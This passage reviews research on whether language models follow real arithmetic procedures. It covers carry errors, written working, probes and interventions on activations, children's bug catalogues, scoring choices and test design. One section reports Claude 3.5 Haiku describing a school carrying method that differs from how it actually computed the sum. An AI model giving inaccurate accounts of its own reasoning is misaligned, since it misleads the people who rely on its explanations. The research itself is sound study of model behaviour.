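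GPT-6.1 Sol made too few errors to show whether it makes them at a constant rate per column. At one error per 9,600 columns, it would miss on average about 0.6 of the twenty 300-digit sums and about 2 of the twenty 1,000-digit sums. It missed 2 of the 300-digit sums and 1 of the 1,000-digit sums, which is compatible with that rate and with many others.

The wrong answers may also have little to do with carrying. Those from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A wrong carry normally changes one digit, or a few if the next columns pass it on, so it can't explain hundreds of wrong digits. Leaving out or repeating a digit while copying could, because it would shift every digit on one side of the mistake by one place. The model may then have added every column correctly and still got almost every digit of the answer wrong.

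Testers could learn more with little extra work by giving the models the same sums again. If a model usually succeeds on the second attempt, the first error was probably a slip. If it fails repeatedly at the same column, its procedure probably has a gap there, and testers could look for the gap with much shorter sums that contain the same digits.

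## What written working and internal measurements add

When a model gets a thousand-digit sum wrong, the answer alone may not show whether it lost a carry or skipped a digit while copying. The steps it wrote before answering, or its activations, might show which. Either kind of evidence could also help show whether the model follows a rule or relies on a set of patterns, provided that it uses the steps it writes or the quantities researchers find inside it.

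### Multiplying with and without written working

A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence for each token it produces. To answer 4,738 × 6,251 directly, it has to handle sixteen single-digit products and their carries while reading the question and writing eight digits, and hold the intermediate results in its activations, where they may be imprecise. If it writes its working, each result becomes text that it can read back exactly. Each step is about as hard as 8 × 1 or 7 + 5 + 1, and a longer problem just takes more steps.

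A test without written working measures how much of a multiplication the network can do internally. With written working, the test measures whether the model can choose the right steps, do each one correctly and keep track of where it is. Many people can multiply four-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, and we still say they know how to multiply, so failure without working is weak evidence that a model has no rule. Success with working on long, unfamiliar numbers is strong evidence that it can follow a general procedure, even if it has memorized the result of every step, as people memorize their multiplication tables.

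Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked 13 models to calculate the same 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers. The prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to reply with only the number. Where possible, the researchers also wrote the start of the reply, "Answer:", so the model had to continue with its answer. They then repeated the test with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler between each question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the problem. A second task used nested calculations of five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99.

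| Model | Products | Products, with filler | Nested calculations | Nested calculations, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5* | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 97.0% | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 95.1% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 82.7% | 13.6% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 45.8% | 57.0% |
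| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 77.9% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 69.2% | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 65.7% | 72.8% | 61.7% | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 65.8% | 31.5% | 40.2% |
| GLM-5 | 42.2% | 39.2% | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2* | 33.2% | 30.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | 35.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |

The researchers could not write the start of the reply for the three models with an asterisk. Models sometimes wrote out reasoning despite the instruction, and the researchers discarded those replies, a step that tends to leave the easier problems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies to nested calculations with filler, so its 30-point gain was measured on only the remaining 10% or so. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67% on the same task when the researchers only discarded such replies, and 57% when they prevented them.

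Shortcuts for the first and last digits almost never give a whole product of this size, so even the lowest scores in the table show that models combine partial products internally. Baherwani and colleagues report that most models solve over 90% of three-digit products without working, but that the leading models cannot solve five-digit products. They give no figures for this. If GPT-5.5 made mistakes at a steady rate per single-digit product, its accuracy would fall from 98.5% on four digits to about 98% on five. If it does fail on five digits, its accuracy must drop abruptly, which would suggest a limit on what it can do internally rather than an accumulation of slips.

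Filler raised the product scores of six of the ten models without an asterisk by 3 to 10 points, perhaps because the extra tokens give the network more room to calculate. Claude Opus 4.5's results support this explanation. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its score from 71.8% to 80.7%, but repeating it before the question raised the score only to 73.4%. Qwen3-235B doesn't fit the explanation. Without solved examples, filler raised its score from 57.3% to 60.9%, and the score was still 60.7% when the researchers stopped the filler tokens from receiving any information from earlier text. The model can't have been working on the problem at those tokens, so the reason for its gain is unclear.

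Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the prompt. On the researchers' own machines, it got none of the four-digit products right without solved examples and 90.6% right with ten. Adding counting numbers as filler to the ten-example prompt lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, but adding lists of animals or fruits lowered it to about zero, and the model wrote long replies instead of short answers. Through a commercial service, it got 99.3% of the same problems right without filler. Someone who tested it only without examples would have concluded that it couldn't multiply.

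### One model at three stages of training

Training can change what a model writes without changing what it can calculate internally. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers had first trained it on example replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally by rewarding answers that a program could check. Dalton gave each version 128 two-digit sums, 128 four-digit sums and 128 six-digit sums. Each sum appeared twice, once with a request for only the answer and once with a request for step-by-step working. The table includes only sums for which the model finished both replies within 2,048 tokens.

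| Version | Sums included | Answer only | With written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example replies | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Then on better and worse replies | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Then on checked answers (final version) | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final version's gain from written working was statistically significant. That version often failed to stop writing, so its scores come from easier sums, with only 63 six-digit sums included, compared with 127 for the earliest version. On the 290 sums that these two versions both finished, the earliest got 86.6% right without working and the final one 86.9%, so the later training seems to have left the model's internal addition almost unchanged. With working, they got 89.0% and 93.1%, but the difference between their gains could be due to chance.

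Dalton then had each version finish sums from working written by another version. On 77 sums with four or six digits, the final version's working led to more correct answers whichever version continued from it, and all three versions did about equally well when given the same working. The later training apparently improved the working the model writes but had little effect on how well it uses working it is given.

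A separate exchange used 100 sums with two or four digits:

| Version reading the working | Working from the earliest version | Working from the final version | No working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Final | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The earliest version's working had ended in the right answer on 90 of the sums, and the final version's on 97. These figures are so close to the scores in the table that the version reading the working may have just copied the result. On sums this easy, written working also did more harm than good. In ten cases, both versions could do the sum directly, but the earliest version's working led to a wrong answer. After reading that working, the earliest version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times.

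When Dalton cut the working off two-thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, both versions got only 17% to 22% right. The unfinished working probably led them to give partial results, such as the total of a single column. What a model has just written can therefore make it fail a sum it is able to do.

All three versions did best on the sums with the longest carries and worst on sums that only appeared to contain one. One reason may be that long carries are easy to recognize. A column that totals 9 and receives a carry always gives 0, so a long chain produces a row of zeros. One of the test sums was 9999 + 1 = 10000, the only four-digit sum in the test that Dalton also found in the model's public post-training data. At each length, only 98 of the 128 sums were distinct, and the paper doesn't report how many of the repeats had long carries.

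A better test would pair each long carry with a similar sum in which the carry never starts. For example, 17,483 + 32,562 is 50,045, but changing the 8 to a 2 gives 17,423 + 32,562 = 49,985. A model that answered every such sum with a row of zeros would get the second one wrong.

### Using a calculator

A model that writes out its working still has to do each step itself. With a calculator, it only has to choose the operation, copy the numbers in the right order and report the result. If it enters 53 − 34 for 34 − 53, it will get 19 instead of −19 because it set up the problem incorrectly. With thousand-digit numbers, the main risk is a copying error. Testers can separate these mistakes by scoring what the model enters as well as what it reports.

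Running code is much the same, unless the model writes its own program for adding column by column. That program is an exact statement of the rule that anyone can check. It shows that the model can state the rule, though the model may use another method when it adds without the program.

### Asking a model how it got its answer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the network from components whose roles a person can often recognize, then traced how these components affected one another. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. Another finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This method needs no separate carry because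 the estimate is close enough to settle the tens digit.

The researchers also suppressed the components for the last digit, which made the model spread its predictions over several neighbouring numbers. The component for 6 + 9 also helped the model predict the year of a journal volume. When they replaced it with the component for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. These patterns are narrow, but the model uses them for more than problems written as sums.

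When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That description was wrong, because they found that the model had used the same two paths in that conversation. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Its own way of adding developed separately, as training adjusted the network to predict the next token. A model's account of its method is therefore very weak evidence of how it calculates, although it is evidence of which explanations the model has learned.

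This model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have affected the result. Working that comes before the answer can affect it, as the ten faulty calculations in Dalton's study did. But it doesn't have to, since Barman and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B often got a sum right after applying the rule incorrectly. To find out whether an answer depends on the working, researchers have to change the working and see whether the answer changes.

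### Reading the correct answer from a model that gets it wrong

Activations can contain information about the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model got only 1% of about 320,000 such sums wrong, nearly always in the hundreds digit. They trained probes on the activations just before the model wrote that digit, using 800 sums balanced between right and wrong answers. In the last few layers, the best probes identified both the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit with over 90% accuracy. Probes trained to detect errors were right 90% to 95% of the time.

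As with the probes for the sign of a subtraction, the probe may have been doing the arithmetic itself. Sun and colleagues checked this by training probes on the fifth of the model's 26 layers. These could read each digit of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could not read the correct answer well until much later layers. If the probes had been adding the operands themselves, they should have been able to produce the answer by the fifth layer. This makes that explanation less likely, but later layers may contain partial results that are easier for a probe to combine. The researchers think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer.

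The type of probe also made a large difference. A probe that treated the digit as a position on a straight line failed in every layer, while one that treated it as an angle on a circle did well. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the quantity is absent. The mixed test had 800 subtractions and 800 additions, but the paper doesn't report whether any answers were negative.

Finally, the researchers ran an error detector on the model's solutions to word problems, and it correctly flagged 178 wrong steps. When they told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation, it corrected at most 12% of these errors. The model normally got about 94% of such steps right, so if the errors had been random slips, most second attempts should have succeeded. The low correction rate suggests that the model had a lasting difficulty with those particular calculations. However,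 the wrong result was still in the text just above, and the model may have copied it.

### From reading a quantity to changing it

Reading a quantity from a model's activations is the weakest of three internal tests of whether the model uses it. Removing the quantity is a stronger test, and changing it is stronger still.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the quantity | The activations contain no information about it | The model may not use it, or the probe may be calculating it |
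| Removing it lowers accuracy | The model does just as well without it | The removal may have damaged something else |
| Changing it alters the answer exactly as the procedure predicts | The quantity has no role in producing the answer | The procedure may fail on other numbers or lengths |

Dalton looked for all three kinds of evidence about carries. At the end of the question, linear probes identified the carry into a column with 71% accuracy in the earliest version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, the probes were hardly better than that guess. They were trained on at most 192 sums, so more training examples might improve their accuracy.

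To test the effect of removing a carry, Dalton blocked the model from using certain lines of its own working. Blocking a line that applied a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", did little more harm than blocking a random line. Also blocking the line that produced the carry lowered the final version's accuracy from 93% to 54%, while blocking two random lines lowered it to 79%. The model evidently uses the written carry, but can recover it if one of the two lines remains. Digits in other columns also changed and the model sometimes failed to finish, so some of the damage was not specific to the carry. The test covered only a few dozen sums.

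Changing a carry gives a more precise prediction. In 2,347 + 1,236 = 3,583, the units send a carry into the tens. If a model behaved as though that carry were 0 and did everything else correctly, it would answer 3,573. Dalton tried to produce such changes in three ways:

- Shifting the activations along the direction that the probe had found worked no better than shifting them in random directions.
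- A method that learned which part of the activations to swap between two sums gave the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases for the earliest version and 8 of 64, or 12.5%, for the final one.
- Copying all the activations for eight tokens from one sum into another never gave the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

The model may still use carries despite these failures. It may spread a carry over more tokens or layers than Dalton changed, or represent it in a form that these methods can't isolate. The original numbers also remained in the prompt, so the model could have worked out the old carry again. Alternatively, it may have no single quantity corresponding to a carry, like Claude 3.5 Haiku when it combines a rough size with a last digit. A failed intervention rules out only the account the researchers tested, in which a carry is stored in a particular place and form.

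Quirke and colleagues succeeded in changing carries, but in much smaller models. In large models, Baeumel and colleagues have come closest, by replacing the neurons for one column of digits. In Llama 3 8B, this produced exactly the intended change in 49% of subtractions for the units, 19.5% for the tens and 51% for the hundreds. The 100 most important neurons per layer for a given column overlapped by 9% to 20% between addition and subtraction. The researchers take this to mean that the two operations use mostly separate neurons, but the operations probably share some, because two random selections of 100 from the more than 14,000 neurons in a layer would overlap by less than 1%.

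Baeumel and colleagues also tested whether the units neurons control the carry. For 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of these neurons with those from 347 + 415 = 762, in which 7 + 5 makes 12. If the neurons controlled both the units digit and the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the model shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. The same thing happened with carries from the tens to the hundreds. The researchers conclude that other parts of the network probably handle carries. If so, changing those parts together with the units neurons should give 582. According to Dalton's review of earlier work, nobody has yet found a representation in a large model that changes a digit and correctly updates the carry.

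## How to read a partly correct result

Causal interventions require access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. But anyone can collect a model's wrong answers, which often contain more information than its score.

The correct answer to 34 − 53 is −19. A model that leaves out the minus sign answers 19, and so does a model that subtracts in the wrong order. A model that takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 4 − 3 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2, and answers 21. A model that borrows for the tens column, although there is nothing to borrow from, gets 13 − 5 = 8 in that column and answers 81. An exact-match score counts 19, 21 and 81 as equally wrong. The table shows what these and some other faults produce on three problems if the model does everything else correctly.

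| Fault | 34 − 53 | 53 − 34 | 304 − 187 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −19 | 19 | 117 |
| Leaves out the minus sign | 19 | 19 | 117 |
| Always reverses the operands | 19 | −19 | −117 |
| Leaves the final borrow unsettled | 81 | 19 | 117 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column | 21 | 21 | 283 |
| Borrows without reducing the next column | 81 | 29 | 227 |
| Skips over a zero when borrowing | −19 | 19 | 27 |
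| Adds instead of subtracting | 87 | 87 | 491 |

Three of the seven faults don't affect 53 − 34, so a test made up of such problems would miss them.

The problem 53 − 34 also separates the two causes of 19, but only if the model reverses the operands every time. A model that reverses them only when the first number is smaller answers 19 to both problems, as does one that leaves out the sign. Putting the subtraction inside a longer problem with a positive answer, such as 60 + (34 − 53) = 41, can tell these two models apart. A model that reverses the operands gets 60 + 19 = 79, while one that only fails to write minus signs gets 41. The answer 79 is more informative, because a model could also reach 41 by adding 60 and 34 first and then subtracting 53. In (−7) + (−12) = −19, the order of the numbers makes no difference, so a model that answers 19 has trouble with signs, either in the question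 or in the answer.

### Faulty procedures in children's arithmetic

Researchers developed this way of reading errors in the 1970s to diagnose schoolchildren. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit whenever a column came to 10 or more. For 2,975 + 1,828 he got 3,191 instead of 4,803. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing 4 after working out 8 × 6 = 48. For much of a school year, his teacher thought his mistakes were random. The addition came from a word problem that he had set up correctly, but the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

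The researchers described such errors as small changes to a correct procedure and called them bugs, like the faults in computer programs. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) attributed a bug to a child only if the bug predicted which problems the child would get wrong and every digit of the wrong answers, over a whole test. Their catalogue listed 89 bugs in subtraction, including the last four faults in the table above. They distinguished bugs from slips, which are unintended mistakes such as 7 − 3 = 5.

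Many children did not fit any bug. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, reports what a diagnostic program called Debuggy made of 1,013 children's tests:

| Diagnosis | Children |
|---|---|
| No errors | 98 |
| Slips only | 198 |
| One or more consistent bugs | 340 |
| No diagnosis | 377 |

Debuggy found consistent bugs in just under half of the 717 children in the last two rows. According to VanLehn, it failed on the others mainly because they made too many slips. Orey and Burton (1992) reported in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs like Debuggy could not diagnose about half of children. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, used a simpler model, in which a child lacks some of the rules for subtraction or applies rules from other arithmetic tasks. Excluding mistakes in basic number facts, it accounted for about two-thirds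 of the errors that ten-year-olds made on more than 1,500 problems.

The bugs were also unstable. VanLehn gave 67 children two closely matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between, and only three had the same bugs on both. Another 12 got stuck at the same kind of step both times but dealt with it differently. A further 13 got stuck on one test at a step they had no trouble with on the other.

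Brown and VanLehn had predicted that children would switch between related bugs. They proposed that a child who can't carry out a step, such as borrowing from a zero, improvises by skipping it or borrowing from another column, and may improvise differently the next day. Their theory generated only 21 of the 89 known bugs, but it also predicted bugs that nobody had seen, and within three months the researchers found six of them in children's work.

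A bug can also come from the examples a child has studied. Some children always borrow from the leftmost column, so for 733 − 216 they get 427 instead of 517. VanLehn points out that the curricula he knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the leftmost column is also the one next to the units. Those examples also fit the wrong rule, and some children learned it. Shintani's small transformer made a similar error after training on sums in which the hundreds digit only ever came from a carry.

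### Applying the method to language models

Nobody seems to have matched a language model's subtractions against a catalogue of complete faulty procedures, though some studies have done part of this. Jobanputra and colleagues tested for one fault by rescoring negative answers without the sign. Bolton and colleagues sorted wrong digits by column and compared their parity with chance. The formula in *The Shape of Addition* predicts which columns are likely to have a wrong carry. Brown and VanLehn required predictions of entire wrong answers, which none of these studies makes.

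In some ways, models should be easier to diagnose than children. A tester can give a model thousands of problems without teaching it anything, find the faulty procedure that best fits half of its answers, and check whether that procedure also predicts the other half. The check is necessary because there are 89 catalogued bugs, which can also occur together, and some bug or combination will sometimes fit the answers to a short test by chance.

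Testers can check whether a model's fault is stable by changing the prompt instead of retesting a day later. Gemma-2-9B rarely gave the right magnitude for a negative answer when the prompt had no examples, but nearly always did when it had five, so no single fault describes its answers to both prompts.

The catalogue of children's bugs may not suit models, because it consists of variations on the school procedure. A model that combines a rough size with a last digit could make mistakes that no such variation produces. The system described in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) might avoid this problem, because it doesn't need a list of bugs. It infers from pupils' answers how they have wrongly combined basic skills, though for models those skills would have to include the operations that models use. Researchers have hardly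 tested recent models on problems with negative operands. A good starting point would be the 57 bugs that a study cited by VanLehn found in children's addition and subtraction of signed numbers.

### Scoring whole answers or single digits

Exact-match accuracy falls as answers get longer, even if a model stays equally reliable on each digit. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get about 90% of ten-digit answers entirely right, but only 37% of hundred-digit answers.

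Scores that give partial credit can disagree about which wrong answer is better. Suppose one model answers 19 to 34 − 53 and another answers −29. Counting correct digits favors 19, which has both digits right but the wrong sign, over −29, which has the right sign but only one correct digit. Measuring distance from the correct answer, −19, favors −29, which is off by 10 rather than 38. Partial credit can also make a weak model look strong. Qwen3.5-2B got only 56% of Bolton and colleagues' products right, but its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%.

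Shintani's results show why it helps to report both exact match and next-token accuracy, which is how often the model predicts the next token correctly when given the correct earlier ones. On two-digit sums written with an extra zero, next-token accuracy rose from 20% to 33% when digits in the same column shared a position label, but the model still got practically none of the whole answers right. Exact match alone would have missed this improvement, and next-token accuracy alone wouldn't have shown that the model still couldn't do these sums, because the model never had to continue from its own mistakes.

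The choice of score is also central to a dispute about whether larger models gain abilities suddenly. Arithmetic was one of the main examples, since small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right and the largest got 80%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps often come from the score. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, the models improved gradually with size. On larger sets of problems, the smaller models also did better than chance even on exact match, which a short test had been too coarse to detect.

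A rough calculation suggests that exact-match scoring accounts for only part of the jump in GPT-3's three-digit addition. The version with 13 billion parameters got less than 10% of these sums right, and the largest version, about thirteen times bigger, got 80%. If the errors in a three-digit answer are independent, those scores correspond to less than 46% and about 93% accuracy per digit. Accuracy per digit would then have at least doubled, which is a large improvement, though smaller than the more than eightfold rise in exact-match accuracy.

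Jason Wei, who led a 2022 paper on these sudden abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that exact match is often the score people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that on some tests, models stayed at chance level until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even under scores that give partial credit. The choice of score therefore can't explain every sudden improvement.

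Neither smooth nor sudden improvement shows whether a model has learned a rule. A model can improve smoothly by getting better at the easy digits while making no progress on the hard ones. Bai and colleagues' network, which failed to learn multiplication, got 81% of digits right but almost no complete products. Exact match can also rise suddenly long after a model has learned most of a rule, as it did in the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition.

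### How many problems are enough

A model can get a perfect score on a short test and still have a fairly high error rate. If it gets each problem wrong with probability e, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence, which is about 14% for 20 out of 20 and about 1.4% for 220 out of 220. Dividing 3 by the number of problems gives a quick estimate of this limit. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 out of 220 in Mohsenvand's test, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.5% on the same mixture of problems.

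These figures hold only for problems drawn in the same way as the test problems. Suppose a model always fails when a carry passes through several columns, and one problem in a hundred has such a carry. The model would still have an 11% chance of getting all 220 random problems right, but it would get all twenty wrong in a set chosen to have such carries.

Rewording a problem adds less evidence than using a new one. Jobanputra and colleagues tested Gemma-2 and Qwen3 on 450 single-digit subtractions, made by writing 90 problems in five formats. A model that can't do 3 − 5 will probably fail in all five, so one gap in its ability can look like five separate errors. The formats do show how much the wording matters if researchers report a score for each one as well as the average.

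### Other influences on the score

The program that extracts the answer from a model's reply can introduce errors, particularly in the sign. A program that extracts only digits turns −19 into 19, as does one that matches a hyphen but not the longer typographic minus sign. Base models may also write another problem after the answer, so the last number in the reply may not be the answer. Jobanputra and colleagues used "a robust parsing mechanism" to find the final number. If they also used it for the instruction-tuned models, it must have handled minus signs, because four of those models scored 100% on negative answers. Bolton and colleagues' program allowed for commas. A program that stopped at the first comma would have read 21,576 as 21.

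Controlling how numbers split into tokens can make models harder to compare. Jobanputra and colleagues' main test used only single-token numbers, so Qwen3 was tested only on single-digit numbers and OLMo-2 on numbers up to 999. A difference between those two families may therefore reflect the size of the numbers. To compare the families fairly, testers would have to give every model the same problems, with and without separators between the digits.

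Developers can write programs that generate any number of correctly solved arithmetic problems for training. OpenAI's researchers could search GPT-3's training text for their test problems, but such a search is little help with a model trained on millions of similar ones. A model can learn a real procedure from such training, but if the training included subtraction, success at subtraction doesn't show that skill at addition carried over.

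A model's average score depends on the mix of easy and hard problems in the test. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of products right when both operands had one or two digits and 26.5% when both had three. More than half of Bolton and colleagues' problems were the shorter kind, and a different mix would have changed the overall score of 56%. The score also depends on the share of products with many carries. Testing on problems randomly held out from the training data doesn't fix this, since single-column rules can be enough to solve all of them.

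### A compact test

A fairly small set of problems can exclude many of these explanations if testers choose the problems for that purpose.

| Part of the test | Examples | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders of each subtraction | 1,500 − 419 and 419 − 1,500 | The model ignores the order of the operands |
| Answers of equal magnitude from different operations | 634 + 447, 1,500 − 419 and 23 × 47, which all equal 1,081 | The model merely has trouble writing numbers of that size |
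| Negative answers from different operations | (−634) + (−447), 419 − 1,500 and (−23) × 47, which all equal −1,081 | The model merely has trouble writing a minus sign |
| Carries that depend on one digit | 4,726 + 5,273 = 9,999 and 4,726 + 5,274 = 10,000 | The model looks only a few columns ahead for a carry |
| Borrows that depend on one digit | 7,385 − 2,384 = 5,001 and 7,385 − 2,386 = 4,999 | The model looks only one column ahead for a borrow |
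| Several lengths | Numbers of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 digits | The model has stored the answers, or slips at a steady rate per digit |
| Wrong answers predicted in advance | 19, 21 or 81 for 34 − 53 | The errors are random slips |

Each part can rule out an explanation only if the results follow a certain pattern. If a model gets 634 + 447 and 1,500 − 419 right but fails at 23 × 47, the size of the answer can't be the reason, because all three answers are 1,081. If it fails at all three, size remains a possible reason. A model that correctly writes −1,081 for an addition with that answer but 1,081 for 419 − 1,500 can produce the minus sign, so its error comes from the subtraction.

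If a model makes errors at a constant rate per digit, testers can predict its accuracy on long sums from its accuracy on short ones. A model that gets 90% of ten-digit sums right should then get about 66% of forty-digit sums right (0.9⁴). A score near zero on the forty-digit sums would suggest a limit on the length it can handle.

The predicted wrong answers are useful only if testers write them down before seeing the results. Otherwise, there are so many possible faults that testers can probably find one to fit almost any wrong answer. If a fault predicts the exact wrong answer to ten different three-digit problems, the match is very unlikely to be due to chance.

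Testers should score each combination of order, carry length and number length separately. If a model answers all sixty problems in a combination correctly, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 5%. Testing forty combinations this way would take 2,400 problems. Repeating the missed problems in a second prompt format would show whether the model makes the same mistakes both times.
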